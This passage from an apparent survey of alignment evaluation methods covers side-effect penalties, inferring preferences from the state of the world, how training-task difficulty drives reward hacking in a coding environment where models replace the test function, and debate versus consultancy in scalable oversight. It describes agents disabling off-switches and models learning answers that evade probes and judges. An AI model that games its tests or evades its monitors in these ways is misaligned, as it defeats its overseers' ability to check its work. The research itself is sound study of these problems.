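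| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | passes | passes | fails |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | passes | passes | passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | passes | passes | passes |

The unreachability penalty, measured from the starting state, passes the Sushi environment only because the moving belt makes that state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty therefore stays at its maximum and does not affect the agent's behaviour.

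The failures in this table are better evidence than the passes, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A penalty failed only if none of the eight weights worked, but a pass may depend on tuning that a designer could do only by already knowing which side effect to look for.

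### What a smaller suite would have shown

Without Sushi, the starting-state baseline with relative reachability would have passed every test, and it would have been the sensible choice because it doesn't require simulating what would have happened otherwise. Without Vase, the inaction baseline would have looked as good as the stepwise one. Without Box, there would have been no reason to prefer relative reachability to plain unreachability, and any penalty would have looked nearly pointless, because an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, where 1 is the desired behaviour.

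Those omissions mostly turn a clear winner into a tie. The ranking reverses when a fourth environment is added, in which the agent can disable an off-switch that would end the episode before it reaches its goal. The reversal appears between two versions of undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline, one that penalises only losses of reachability and one that penalises changes in either direction. On Vase, the agent passes with the losses-only version, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and incurs no penalty, but fails with the either-direction version by offsetting. In the off-switch environment, the agent disables the switch under the losses-only version, because staying active increases what it can reach, and leaves the switch alone under the either-direction version.

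The off-switch environment also produced conflicting results. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent using AUP with a starting-state baseline disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments used a learning agent and a penalty weight tuned to the environment, while Turner and colleagues used an agent that planned nine steps ahead and a fixed weight of 0.67. Either difference might explain the conflict, but neither paper isolates the cause.

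### From small grids to SafeLife

These grids have few states and one side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offers a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns earn nothing but are easily disturbed, and disturbing one can set off a long chain of changes. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent, so the score itself uses inaction as its baseline.

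Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary reward from a network trained to compress images of the game into one number. They compared AUP with the same learning algorithm with no penalty, and with a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
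|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

Spawners are cells that keep producing new life at random. The other three tasks are static until the agent acts, so the starting state is nearly the same as the inaction state used for scoring. The simple penalty therefore comes close to penalising the test score directly. Someone who cared mainly about side effects and tested only on static levels could reasonably have chosen the simple penalty over AUP. When the levels change by themselves, the agent with that penalty wanders and usually achieves nothing. This repeats the lesson of Sushi in an environment with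 billions of states.

The effect of adding auxiliary rewards also reversed between environments. In the small grids, adding them reduced side effects without hurting task performance. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well but four or eight worked worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They suspected that one was enough because the values of different goals rise and fall together, but they had no explanation for why more would hurt.

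The size of AUP's benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. Turner and colleagues trained agents on sets of eight random levels and tested them on the same levels, and AUP's results varied with the set. In a separate experiment on the easy building task, AUP with the same default settings left just over half the side effects, rather than 28%.

### Later criticism of the baseline

The 2018 experiments favoured the stepwise baseline, but two years later some of the same researchers advised against it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) bases the argument on an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door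 is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open. A measure that counts changes in either direction would even penalise the agent for closing it. The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so it gives the agent a reason to close the door.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because the agent should undo the side effects of doing the task. It should not undo the result the task was meant to achieve. The stepwise baseline prevents both kinds of offsetting, and the inaction baseline permits both. The 2020 paper recommends combining the inaction baseline with a task reward that continues for as long as the result lasts, for example while the vase is intact.

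Their experiments could not settle the matter because none of the environments rewards the agent for a rescue that it could then undo, and the door appears only as a worked example. They reused Sushi and Box, but their "Vase" is a different environment from the 2018 one of the same name. In their version, the vase stands on the shortest path and there is no belt.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that a continuing reward fixes offsetting, which they regard as unsolved. The reward may be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm, many tasks have no moment of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to resist shutdown.

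Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans also object to using inaction as the standard of safety. If an agent is driving on a motorway, doing nothing for one step probably means a crash. The 2018 paper had already noted that on a winding road the default outcome is always a crash, so the penalty would ignore coffee spilled in the car. In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A large penalty weight then stops the agent from acting at all, while a small one allows real damage. Designers often start with a large weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

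### Reading preferences from the state of the world

An impact penalty penalizes all change, including change that people would welcome. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) instead infer preferences from the starting state. They assume that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for some time and has already arranged it to suit herself. If a fragile vase stands intact in a busy room, Alice has probably been walking round it.

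Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), describes each state by features such as the number of broken vases, and looks for the weights $\theta$ that Alice places on them. It considers every past that could have led to the observed state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The model of Alice assumes she nearly always picks the best action when the stakes are high and acts almost at random when they are low. RLSP chooses the $\theta$ that makes $s_0$ most probable, allowing for a prior, and adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

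Suppose, as a simplified case, that Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a one-half chance of surviving each crossing. If she does care, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase after five crossings therefore favours "she cares" by about 32 to 1. If the vase stands in a corner that Alice never had reason to visit, it survives whether or not she cares, so its survival is not evidence either way.

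In small rooms, Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with the specified reward alone, a penalty on any change from the starting features, and relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| Room | Specified reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
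| Apples to harvest | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Train needs batteries, reward mentions it | passes | only with a small weight | only with a small weight | passes |
| Train needs batteries, reward omits it | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The penalty for changes from the starting state made the robot break the toy train to keep it in one place. In the apples environment, the designer specified no reward, and RLSP inferred the task from two apples already in a basket. Inferring tasks this way may not be desirable, since a robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one somebody gave it.

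The ranking reverses in the last room, for the same reason as in the simplified case. Alice's route never came near the vase, so RLSP learned nothing about it and the robot walked into it on the way to its own goal. The robot no longer did this when RLSP was not given Alice's starting state and treated every state as equally likely. Some of her possible routes then passed the vase, so the fact that it was still intact became informative. The ranking in this room therefore depends on what RLSP assumes about where Alice started, which is an earlier state than the one the robot starts from.

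RLSP also requires an assumption about how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, almost any goal could explain what she did. If it is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid, but it gets worse at inferring which tasks she was trying to do, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples very much.

Other failures come from assuming that somebody arranged the world on purpose. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. Several people may also have shaped it while getting in one another's way. People also value some things they did not arrange, such as the oxygen in the air, and RLSP would miss those.

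Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method to simulated robots, using learned models that work backwards from an observed state. Their version, Deep RLSP, is designed to recover a skill from a few snapshots of a robot that already has it. On Hopper, its ranking against GAIL, the imitation technique from the previous section, depended on whether a fall ended the episode. When it did, GAIL scored 813 and Deep RLSP 47 with ten snapshots. They then scored the same trained policies in a variant where a fall reduces reward but the episode continues, and GAIL got 784 to Deep RLSP's 2,998. The Deep RLSP robots hopped and often fell over, while the GAIL robots stood still or toppled slowly. There were only three seeds, but the gaps are much larger than the standard errors.

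A much simpler method, which rewards the robot for staying similar to the average snapshot, also did well. With ten snapshots, it scored 12,829 to Deep RLSP's 7,917 at making a simulated cheetah run backwards. On a balancing task, it scored 3 to Deep RLSP's 335, but that result is weak because a standard error of 333 over three seeds suggests that Deep RLSP succeeded once and failed twice.

### Work since then

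Nearly all of these results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from gridworlds and simulated robots. They show how a baseline can fail, but not how often it would fail in a language-model agent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) presents a general theory that treats the starting state as one kind of implicit human choice and also covers explicit rewards and punishments.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP's penalty to language-model agents. They replace its value functions with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human. The penalty's weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, which addresses the difficulty of choosing it in advance. On software tasks and text-based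 games, the rate of violations came close to their target. Their guarantee still requires that an agent made cautious enough will stop causing harm. Such an agent always takes the baseline action, so the designer has to find a baseline action that is safe, and the driver on the motorway has none.

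## Setting the difficulty of the training tasks

Task difficulty affects a comparison of alignment techniques in two ways. If the tasks are far too easy or too hard for the model, every technique scores about the same, which hides any real difference between them. Difficulty also changes how strongly training favours cheating, because a model gains more reward from exploiting a loophole when it cannot do the task honestly.

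The usual measure of difficulty is the model's solve rate before training. This rate depends on the model as well as the task, so a data set that is hard for a small model may be trivial for a larger one. It does not measure how hard the answers are for a judge to check.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when the tasks are so hard that every technique scores near zero, and a ceiling effect when they are so easy that every technique scores near the maximum. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows how quickly a difference can vanish. It gives the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ as

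$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose technique A produces a model one unit more able than technique B does. On tasks midway between their abilities, the two models solve 62% and 38%. On tasks four units harder, they solve 2.9% and 1.1%, and on tasks four units easier, 98.9% and 97.1%. The difference in ability is the same throughout, but the gap in scores falls from 24 points to less than 2, a gap that ordinary noise could easily reverse.

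In this model A is always at least slightly ahead. The true order can change only if A does better at some difficulties and B at others, and then the mix of tasks decides the winner, just as the mix of starting states did. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write the measured gap between two models as an average over the benchmark's $n$ tasks:

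$$D_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\Delta(z)$ is the gap between the two models at difficulty $z$. They proved that $D_B$ differs from the gap under any other mix of difficulties by at most $L \times W$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty and $W$ is the average distance the tasks would have to move along the scale to match the other mix. If the gap under the intended mix is larger than $L \times W$, the benchmark is certain to rank the two models correctly.

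For HumanEval, a set of coding problems, $W$ is 0.148 when the intended mix is an even spread of difficulty. If $L$ were 0.5, the measured gap could be off by up to 7.4 points, enough to reverse a 5-point lead. That is a worst case, but ten of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues examined had a $W$ of at least 0.10.

One simple precaution is to use tasks of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that tasks on which most agents succeed barely distinguish between them. When the two selections differed, tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% preserved rankings better than the easiest tasks. Both papers compare the abilities of models, not alignment techniques, but the difficulty of the training tasks can also push a hacking rate towards 0% or 100%.

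### Easier problems, less hacking

Wong and colleagues tested this in their coding environment, where Qwen3-4B can replace `run_tests()` with a function of its own. They sampled 16 answers to each LeetCode problem before training and built three data sets of 992 problems. The hard set, their standard one, leaves out every problem the model always solved and has a starting solve rate of 20%. The medium set is a random sample without that filter and has a solve rate of 38%. The easy set contains the 992 easiest problems and has a solve rate of 49%. They ran each set-up with ten seeds for 400 training steps and always used the same test problems.

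Without a monitor, all the runs on the hard set ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set. Hacking also took over about 70 steps later on the easy set. Even among runs that hacked, those on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher on the test problems afterwards. Easier problems also reduced hacking when a probe or a language-model judge penalised suspicious answers.

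A model that has not hacked after 400 steps may start to with more training. Wong and colleagues therefore continued all the easy runs to 800 steps and found almost the same hacking rates and test performance as before, so some runs seem to settle on honest solutions for good. The evidence is a little weaker than the doubled length suggests, because the learning rate shrinks during a run and late updates change the model less.

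These results affect the choice of data set for comparing remedies. Suppose that three runs in ten still hack with a remedy. On the hard set, where all ten hack without it, the drop is unlikely to be chance. On the easy set, where six hack without it, ten seeds are too few to reliably distinguish the drop from chance. A remedy's effect is therefore easier to detect on the hard set, but some remedies may fail there even though they would work on easier problems.

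### What honesty and hacking earn

The rewards in the coding environment, 3 points for passing and 0.5 for compiling, help explain the result. If the model solves a share $s$ of problems honestly and its code always compiles, an honest attempt earns $3s + 0.5$ on average, while a successful hack earns 3.5. Without a penalty, hacking therefore earns more at any solve rate below 100%, and difficulty only changes how soon it becomes the model's main strategy.

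The timing depends partly on GRPO. If $m$ of the 16 answers in a group pass and the rest compile but fail, each passing answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{16 - m}{m}}$$

With a solve rate of 20%, a typical group has about three honest passes, and a single hack gets the advantage of 1.73 calculated earlier. With a solve rate of 49%, there are about eight honest passes, and the hack's advantage is only 0.88. Training on the easy set therefore reinforces a rare hack about half as strongly, and reinforces honest solutions more often. Some runs may become good at the honest solution before they produce enough hacks to learn from.

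A monitor can change which strategy pays best. Suppose it has accuracy $a$, meaning that it catches a share $a$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $1 - a$ of honest attempts, and that every flag costs 3 points. The average rewards are then

$$\text{honest} = 3s + 0.5 - 3(1 - a), \qquad \text{hack} = 3.5 - 3a$$

and honesty pays better when

$$a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

Wong and colleagues work out one such case, for a monitor with 90% accuracy and a solve rate of about 35%, the average by the time hacking breaks out. They calculate an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, which matches the formulas. The formulas and the thresholds in the table extend that case to the three data sets, but Wong and colleagues did not calculate or test them.

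| Data set | Starting solve rate | Honest attempt, no monitor | Hack, no monitor | Advantage of a single hack | Monitor accuracy above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 1.10 | 3.50 | 1.73 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 38% | 1.64 | 3.50 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Easy | 49% | 1.97 | 3.50 | 0.88 | 0.755 |

The thresholds are based on the assumptions that honest code always compiles, that a hack always works, and that the monitor's mistakes are random and equally common for hacks and honest attempts. They are also calculated from the solve rate at the start of training, but the threshold on the hard set falls from 0.90 to 0.825 as the model's solve rate rises from 20% to 35%.

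On these assumptions, a penalty based on an 85%-accurate monitor would start out too weak on the hard set but strong enough on the other two. Its ranking against another remedy could therefore depend on the data set. For example, a remedy that stopped half the runs from hacking at every difficulty might beat the penalty on hard problems and lose to it on easy ones. No experiment has yet shown such a reversal, but the calculation is a reason to look for one.

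The size of the penalty matters too. If a flag deducts only 1.5 points, a hack still earns 2.0 even when the monitor catches every hack, which is more than an honest attempt earns at the start on any of the three data sets. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that penalties at half the usual weight did not reduce hacking at all. Doubling the penalty to 6 points lowers the threshold on the hard set to 0.70. But when Wong and colleagues combined that weight with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated into producing wrong answers that the probe did not flag.

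Real monitors make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. If a monitor catches a share $r$ of hacks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, a 3-point penalty gives honest attempts a higher average reward than hacks when $r - f > 1 - s$. In a check before training, the probe in the coding environment caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of other answers, so the solve rate would have to exceed 59%. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%, so the solve rate would have to exceed 36%. By this estimate, the judge is accurate enough at the start of training for the medium and easy sets, but the probe is not accurate enough for any of the sets. These are best cases, because models learned to write answers that both monitors missed, and a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked.

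In another experiment, Wong and colleagues rewarded partly correct programs in proportion to the number of tests passed, which raised the average reward in each group without making the problems easier. As expected, the first 50 hacks then had a smaller advantage. Hacking began slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and hacking ended up about as common as it was without the partial rewards. Weaker reinforcement of early hacks is probably not the whole reason easier problems helped.

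### The spread and order of difficulty

The same average solve rate can describe very different data sets. If the model solves every problem 20% of the time, a single hack has about the same advantage wherever it occurs. If the model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, the average is still 20%, but a hack on one of the unsolved problems has more than twice that advantage. On those problems, GRPO has nothing to reinforce except compiling and hacking. Reporting the share of problems that the model never solves, along with the average, would show this difference.

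The order of the problems also affects when hacking begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode, most of them with the same loophole and rewards as in the coding environment above. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Putting the easy problems first, without changing the set of problems, led to an earlier onset than many of the other orders did.

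The same mechanism may explain both this result and the apparently contradictory finding that easier problems reduce hacking. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first order concentrates the hard problems at the end, where correct answers are rare and compete less with any hack the model has found. Wong and colleagues instead made the whole data set easier and shuffled it. They recommend "using curriculum learning or decreasing dataset difficulty", but they tested only the lower difficulty, and the results in *SimHack* are a reason for caution about easy-first curricula, the most common kind.

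Deng and colleagues also used a simulator, fitted to earlier runs, to choose four problem orders meant to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average under these orders than under four ordinary ones. This effect could easily exceed the difference between two remedies, yet many papers may not report the order. Teams that compare remedies on the same problems should therefore also use the same order, or the same set of random orders.

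### How hard the loophole is

A hard task encourages cheating only if cheating is easier than solving it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) varied the difficulty of the loophole instead of the task. The prompt contained a hint that gave away the answer, and in some versions the model had to work out the hint, such as "3x3+3" instead of "12". Models took longer to exploit the harder hints, but in every version the reward eventually came close to its maximum. If training had stopped early, making the hint harder would have appeared to prevent cheating.

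Models can hack less on harder tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles went on to hack coding problems, but less often on LeetCode than on the easier HumanEval. The paper attributes this to hacks being harder to carry out on LeetCode. A low hacking rate on hard tasks may therefore reflect a lack of skill at hacking, and a remedy tested on those tasks could be wrongly credited for it.

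Difficulty can also affect hacking without any further training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted a hidden solution file and an exploitable bug in three text games: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. They made the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses or adding disks, and ran five models ten times at each level. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty. Ten runs per level give only a rough estimate of each rate, but the repeated rise across models and games is more convincing than any single estimate.

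The reward calculation cannot explain this result, since the models were not learning from these games. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside three models. They used everyday stories without hacking to find a pattern of activations that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, this "task badness" signal rose over the turns before a hack. Subtracting a moderate amount of it from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B made the model cheat less, but subtracting too much made it treat failing tests as passing.

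This suggests that removing the signal might work as an alignment technique, but how useful it appears would depend on task difficulty. On tasks that the model nearly always solves, there is little of the signal to remove, so the technique might look useless. The starting model also matters. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal separated hacking runs from honest successes but not from honest failures.

### Easy starts and curricula

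A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks a system trains on as it improves, and it often begins with easy ones. If a curriculum beats ordinary training, the cause may be the rule or simply the easier tasks. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) separated these two explanations using simulated four-legged robots in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* Their study concerns machine learning in general, but the same confusion can arise with any alignment technique that changes the training tasks.

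They ran fourteen methods on five robots with five seeds each, 350 runs in total. Every method used the same learning algorithm and the same number of training steps for a given robot. Eight numbers, including slope and stair height, describe a terrain, and a difficulty setting $d$ scales them from flat ground at 0 to their full range at 1. The baseline, domain randomisation (DR), draws terrains at random from the full range.

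Two controls change only the difficulty of those random terrains. DR-easy always trains at $d = 0.1$, and DR-mixed draws a new $d$ for each terrain. Neither control tracks the robot's progress. The table compares them with four of the curricula:

- Terrain-CL gives the robot harder terrain when it succeeds and easier terrain when it makes little progress.
- PLR⊥ stores random terrains from the full range and replays the ones with the highest scores on an estimate of how much the robot can still learn.
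- SFL does the same, but favours terrains that the robot crosses about half the time.
- ACCEL works like PLR⊥ except that its new terrains are easy, and it makes small changes to the ones it replays.

The scores are average success rates on random terrain at $d = 0.25$ and on terrain that no method trained on, such as regular stairs and trenches.

| Method | Easy terrain in training | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
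|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | no special share | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| DR-easy | all of it | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| DR-mixed | some | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain-CL | mainly early on | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | all new terrain | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PLR⊥ | no special share | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| SFL | no special share | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |

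On Go1's random terrain, ACCEL gains 19 points over DR, but DR-easy gains 27 without a curriculum. On Barkour, ACCEL gains 34 points and DR-easy 39. Someone who compared only ACCEL with DR might therefore credit the curriculum for a gain that easier terrains can produce without one. Comparing ACCEL with PLR⊥ has the same problem, because the two differ both in how they edit terrains and in how easy their new terrains are.

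On held-out terrain, the curricula contribute something beyond the easy start. Terrain-CL beats DR by 15.6 points on the Go1 robot, and DR-easy accounts for 8.4 of those points. On the Barkour robot, Terrain-CL beats DR by 20.5 points, and DR-easy accounts for 6.0. The easy start therefore explains about half of Terrain-CL's lead on Go1 and less than a third on Barkour.

The choice of test can also reverse the ranking. On Barkour, SFL trails DR-easy by 28 points on random terrain but leads it by 17 on held-out terrain. The standard deviations across seeds are all below 3 points, so the reversal is very unlikely to be noise. Training only on easy terrain seems to prepare a robot well for mild random terrain but poorly for structured obstacles.

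Some of the ties may be ceiling effects. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that even a Go1 that follows its commands perfectly would cover the required distance only about 70% of the time, because some commands make it turn. DR-easy, DR-mixed and Terrain-CL all score between 61% and 63% on Go1's random terrain, which leaves little room for any of them to beat the others. The limit for Barkour is about 95%, so the tie there between DR-easy and Terrain-CL is better evidence that they perform equally well on mild terrain. On the same random terrains scaled up to $d = 0.5$, Terrain-CL scored 29.2% on Barkour and DR-easy scored 20.9%.

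Floor effects also appeared. At full difficulty, no method solved more than 5% of terrains on Barkour or on two of the other robots. On Spot, one of those two, all fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9% even at $d = 0.25$. A team that tested only on that random terrain would have had little reason to prefer any method, although success on Spot's held-out terrain ranged from 8.0% to 23.2%.

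These rankings apply to one learning algorithm and a fixed amount of training. Scores on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended, so a method that learns slowly might have caught up with more time.

The easy-start control also applies to work on reward hacking. If a remedy comes with an easier data set or a warm-up on easy problems, the rival remedy and a run with no remedy should get the same problems. In the coding environment, the easy set alone reduced the share of hacking runs from 100% to 60%, and without this control a reader would credit that drop to the remedy. When Wong and colleagues combined easier data with better monitoring in their other two environments, they undid each change in turn and found that the easier data had slightly hurt the probe in the biography task.

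## Setting how far the system outstrips its overseer

Solve rates measure how hard a task is for the model in training, but some alignment techniques are designed for tasks that are too hard for the overseer, the person or model that judges the work. For these techniques, difficulty is the system's advantage over its overseer in knowledge or ability. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. To study it on questions with known answers, they usually replace the human overseer with a weaker language model. They choose how large the system's advantage is and what it consists of, and either choice can change which technique wins.

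### Debate, consultancy and the unaided judge

In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. In consultancy, one strong model argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. In direct answering, the simplest baseline, the judge decides without help.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these protocols on nine tasks, with 128 two-choice questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The consultant argued for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another.

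In three of the tasks, the advisers could read an article that the judge could not, and a tool checked that their quotations were real. Debate beat consultancy, and it also beat direct answering without the article, except when Gemma 7B was the judge. But every judge did best when it read the article and answered alone, so debate ranks first only when the judge has no access to the source.

In five other tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so the gap was one of ability. Debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the judge. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate, GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037), and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters it was judging. That makes sense,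 but a single modest p-value among many comparisons is weak evidence that debate helps even judges of intermediate ability. These models are also long out of date.

### Who picks the side

Random assignment makes consultancy look weak, because half the time the consultant argues for a falsehood. Let $q$ be the share of questions on which it argues for the right answer, $r$ the judge's accuracy on those questions, and $w$ the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

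$$\text{accuracy under consultancy} = q\,r + (1-q)\,w$$

Debate always presents both answers, so its score doesn't depend on $q$, the probability that the consultant argues for the correct answer. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time under debate. Under consultancy, suppose the judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant argues for the correct answer ($r = 0.9$) and 30% of the time when it argues for the wrong one ($w = 0.3$). If the consultant's side is assigned at random, the judge is right 60% of the time and consultancy loses. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 88% of the time, the judge is right 83% of the time and consultancy wins. The two methods tie at $q = 0.75$.

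The verdict did change in this way when Kenton and colleagues looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the rest. Judges were now more accurate under consultancy than under debate when an article was hidden. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under either, and the weaker judges did better under consultancy.

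Consultants, however, persuaded the judge about as often when they were wrong as when they were right, whereas judges of a debate caught many more of the adviser's mistakes. If the judge's verdict served as a training reward, consultancy would be more likely to reinforce those mistakes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that doesn't depend on $q$, the agent score difference, which is the adviser's reward for arguing for the true answer minus its reward for arguing for the false one. In the invented example, a consultant persuades the judge 90% of the time with the truth and 70% with a falsehood, a difference of 20 points, while a debater wins 75% of the time with the truth and 25% with a falsehood, a difference of 50 points. Debate therefore gives the stronger incentive to be honest, even where consultancy is more accurate.

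It is reasonable either to let the model pick its side or to assign one at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, and in ordinary use the model picks its own side. Random assignment is a stress test, useful to people who worry that the model may be trying to mislead them.

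### Varying the gap on purpose

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated the width of the gap as the main variable. They had many pairs of models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

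$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another looks for it, general ability helped the attacker much more than the inspector. If two techniques' success rates fall at different speeds as the gap between system and overseer widens, their ranking can reverse, and a test at a single gap size would not show this.

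For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, a simulated escape from an AI company. These figures assume the best number of intermediate overseers, each supervising the next. Debate's lead is mostly due to guessing, since a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The tasks also differ between games, so the figures cannot be used to rank techniques for the same job.

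A single rating may also measure the wrong gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model write an answer and defend it, then added a critic that was free to agree or disagree. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. The baseline was consultancy without forced lying, in which the same model defended its answer without a critic. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

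| Task | Adviser / judge | Adviser's solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Visual logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
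| Visual logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solve rate, yet debate helped only one of them. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was a better predictor. Debate helped when the critic was better at this than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% after a critic's input. This is still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and the two conditions always held or failed together, but it takes few resources to test before running a larger comparison.

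Judge strength may change which of two protocols performs better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with disagreement resolution, in which two advisers look for the point their disagreement depends on and may change their minds. On difficult questions where exactly one adviser began with the right answer, disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%. When the advisers were always GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones.

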